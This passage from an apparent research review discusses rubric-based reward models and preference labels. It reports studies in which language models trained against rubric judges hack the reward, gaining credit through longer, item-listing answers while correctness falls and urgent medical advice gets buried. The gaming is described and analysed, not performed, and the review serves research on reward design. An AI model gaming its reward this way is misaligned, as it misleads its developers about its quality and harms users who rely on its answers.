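Other models have learned to satisfy a rubric while getting worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, the judge gives credit that an answer hasn't earned. They trained a model on medical questions with a fairly weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge newly credited it with meeting. All three rejected 39% of these credits early in training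 and 65% later. In the rejected cases, the answer typically met only half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. With a better judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

In the second case, the judge applies the rubric properly but the rubric is incomplete. The three strong models compared answers from before and after training with the better judge. They favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

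The illustration with 16 replies can't produce an overall loss, because t falls by at most one point for each point x gains. Here the qualities outside the rubric apparently fell by more than the listed ones rose. Those qualities, such as correctness and conciseness, are easy to put into words, but the rubrics gave them little weight. In a sample of 500 rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judges in both comparisons were language models.

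*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal on HealthBench. Training with rubrics raised a small model's score on criteria of the kind it had trained on from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, agreed on by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. When given the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be hidden in a long text.

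The researchers blame adding up criteria. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. A model could therefore get a higher reward by dropping the most important advice and naming one more relevant item.

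To test the explanation, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only when an answer met all the criteria in a group, which recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, while making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing. Their own method, which also cancels a group's credit for serious failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the doctors' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Adding up criteria is therefore probably only part of the problem.

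In medicine, two judges working without a rubric usually favoured the untrained model's answers. In creative and other writing, where a rubric might seem most likely to miss what matters, they almost always favoured the trained model's. This counts against a simple rule that rubrics work for facts and fail for style. But both judges were language models, which may share a bias towards long, thorough text, so human readers would be a better test. The untrained model may also have been a poor writer to begin with.

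A developer can check for these problems during training, but the usual check catches only one of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge mark the model's answers every 20 training steps and counts the criteria on which only the weaker judge gives credit. Because both judges use the same rubric, this check won't reveal a missing criterion, so someone also has to compare the answers without the rubric.

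### Recovering the rules from the labels

Researchers have also worked in the opposite direction, looking for a short list of rules that would reproduce existing preference labels. If a few stated rules reproduced nearly every label, having raters follow a rubric would lose little information about their preferences.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model read labelled pairs of answers and propose rules that might explain each label, such as "select the more polite output". They merged similar rules, tested each against the labels and kept the few that worked best. A language model then used these rules to label new pairs.

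On ordinary data, the list made little difference to OpenAI's GPT-4o, because its own preferences already matched the raters' well. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels and started again. Without a list, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time. With rules drawn from 65 pairs, it agreed 66% of the time, and 61% in a larger test. A short list clearly carries information about the verdicts, but GPT-4o still got more than a third of them wrong, compared with half for guessing. Some of those errors probably occurred because the model had difficulty applying perverse rules, since the older GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same lists.

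The rules can reveal habits that no guideline asked for. A rule to choose the answer with a numbered list matched 73% of verdicts in one dataset and 72% in another, among the cases where it applied. Findeis and colleagues stress that this doesn't show raters were looking for numbered lists. Different sets of rules can fit the same labels equally well, and it may be that none of them describes how anyone decided.

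Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, measured more directly how much such features can explain. They analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, software found up to 32 ways paired answers tended to differ, and a language model described each in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then predicted the labels from these features and compared the results with those of a conventional reward model.

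The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the predictions give answer A better odds in a pair that A won than in a pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The researchers calculated that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, although only about four features applied to a typical pair.

The remaining third could include tacit qualities, combinations of features, or ordinary features that the software missed. The reward model was also far from perfect. Some of what neither method predicted must be raters' inconsistency, and some may be real preferences. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) looked inside a reward model and met the same uncertainty. Some answers lay far from every quality the researchers had named, and the researchers couldn't say what determined those answers' scores.

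One of the seven datasets included raters' written reasons. In 60.4% of cases, the reason matched at least one of the features that distinguished the two answers, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from those that didn't apply. The reasons therefore often described real differences between the answers, but those differences may not have decided the raters' choices.

*SpeechCritic* (2026), in which people compared recordings of speech, reports a much higher figure. Their votes on five named qualities reproduced about 92% of the majority's overall verdicts. Because people supplied those votes themselves, a halo effect could have brought the votes into line with the overall verdict. The researchers also left out comparisons with no clear majority, which are probably the hardest to explain. They don't claim that the five qualities are complete or caused the verdicts.

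Naming the qualities can even improve predictions. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ran experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. They had a language model find ten named dimensions for each topic, such as a film's emotional depth. Models restricted to these dimensions predicted people's further choices better, and improved again when people could correct what the model had inferred about them. With only a few choices from each person, a model that considers thousands of possible differences will often pick the wrong ones. A short list prevents some of those mistakes, even if it leaves out a difference that matters.

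That advantage may be smaller for chatbot answers. The named dimensions covered 14% to 17% of the variation among dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% among chatbot answers, which suggests that chatbot answers differ in more ways than a list of 15 dimensions can describe. Much of the uncovered variation may not affect anyone's preference, though, so the 6% figure doesn't show how much a rubric would miss.

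Recovered rules are most useful when they reveal a preference that the developer doesn't want. On LMArena, a website where users vote on anonymous chatbots' answers, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and that users often chose toxic content instead. Relabelling the harmful examples improved a reward model's safety results by 37% without reducing its overall performance. Here t is a bias and removing it is an improvement, though the voters might disagree, since the developer replaced their verdicts with its own.

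### The same answers under different instructions

Nobody seems to have had comparable groups of people label the same chatbot answers under different instructions and then compared reward models trained on each set of labels. Balagopalan and colleagues did something similar with models that detect rule violations, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues with rewards in a simple game.

The nearest test for chatbots used a language model as the rater. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score answers to the same requests under six sets of instructions. They then trained a chatbot on preferences derived from each set of scores, without a separate reward model, and averaged its results on five benchmarks. The chatbot averaged 34.03 before this training.

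| Instructions to the labelling model | Average result after training |
|---|---|
| Score one answer at a time, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Score two answers side by side, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Side by side, with explanations | 41.75 |
| Side by side, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Side by side, with general guidelines and explanations | 41.23 |
| Side by side, with detailed guidelines and explanations | 40.33 |

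Explanations and general guidelines made almost no difference, and detailed guidelines made the results about a point worse. He and colleagues suggest that checklists narrowed what the labelling model considered. This seems to contradict the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but the quality of the lists may explain the difference. Language models had written the detailed guidelines, while the rubrics that helped most in *Rubrics as Rewards* came from reference answers.

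The table shouldn't be applied directly to people. The labelling model did best when it scored answers one at a time, but the lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* did better when they compared answers. Length explained much of the lawyers' success. Unlike a language model, human raters can also get tired, worry about keeping their jobs or guess what their colleagues will say.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected human labels in two ways, by asking raters to score each answer from 1 to 7 and by asking which of two answers was better. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the scores gave a different result from the direct choice, counting a tie as a separate result. There were too few human labels for training, so they trained two reward models on labels that GPT-3.5 had produced in the same two ways, and used each model to pick the best of several answers.

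When people then chose between these answers and reference answers, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively. Which reward model looked better therefore depended on whether people judged the answers by choosing or by scoring.

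An experiment on instructions would face the same difficulty. If one group of raters used a rubric and another didn't, evaluators who used the rubric would probably favour the reward model trained on the first group's labels. The researchers would therefore need to evaluate both models with and without the rubric.
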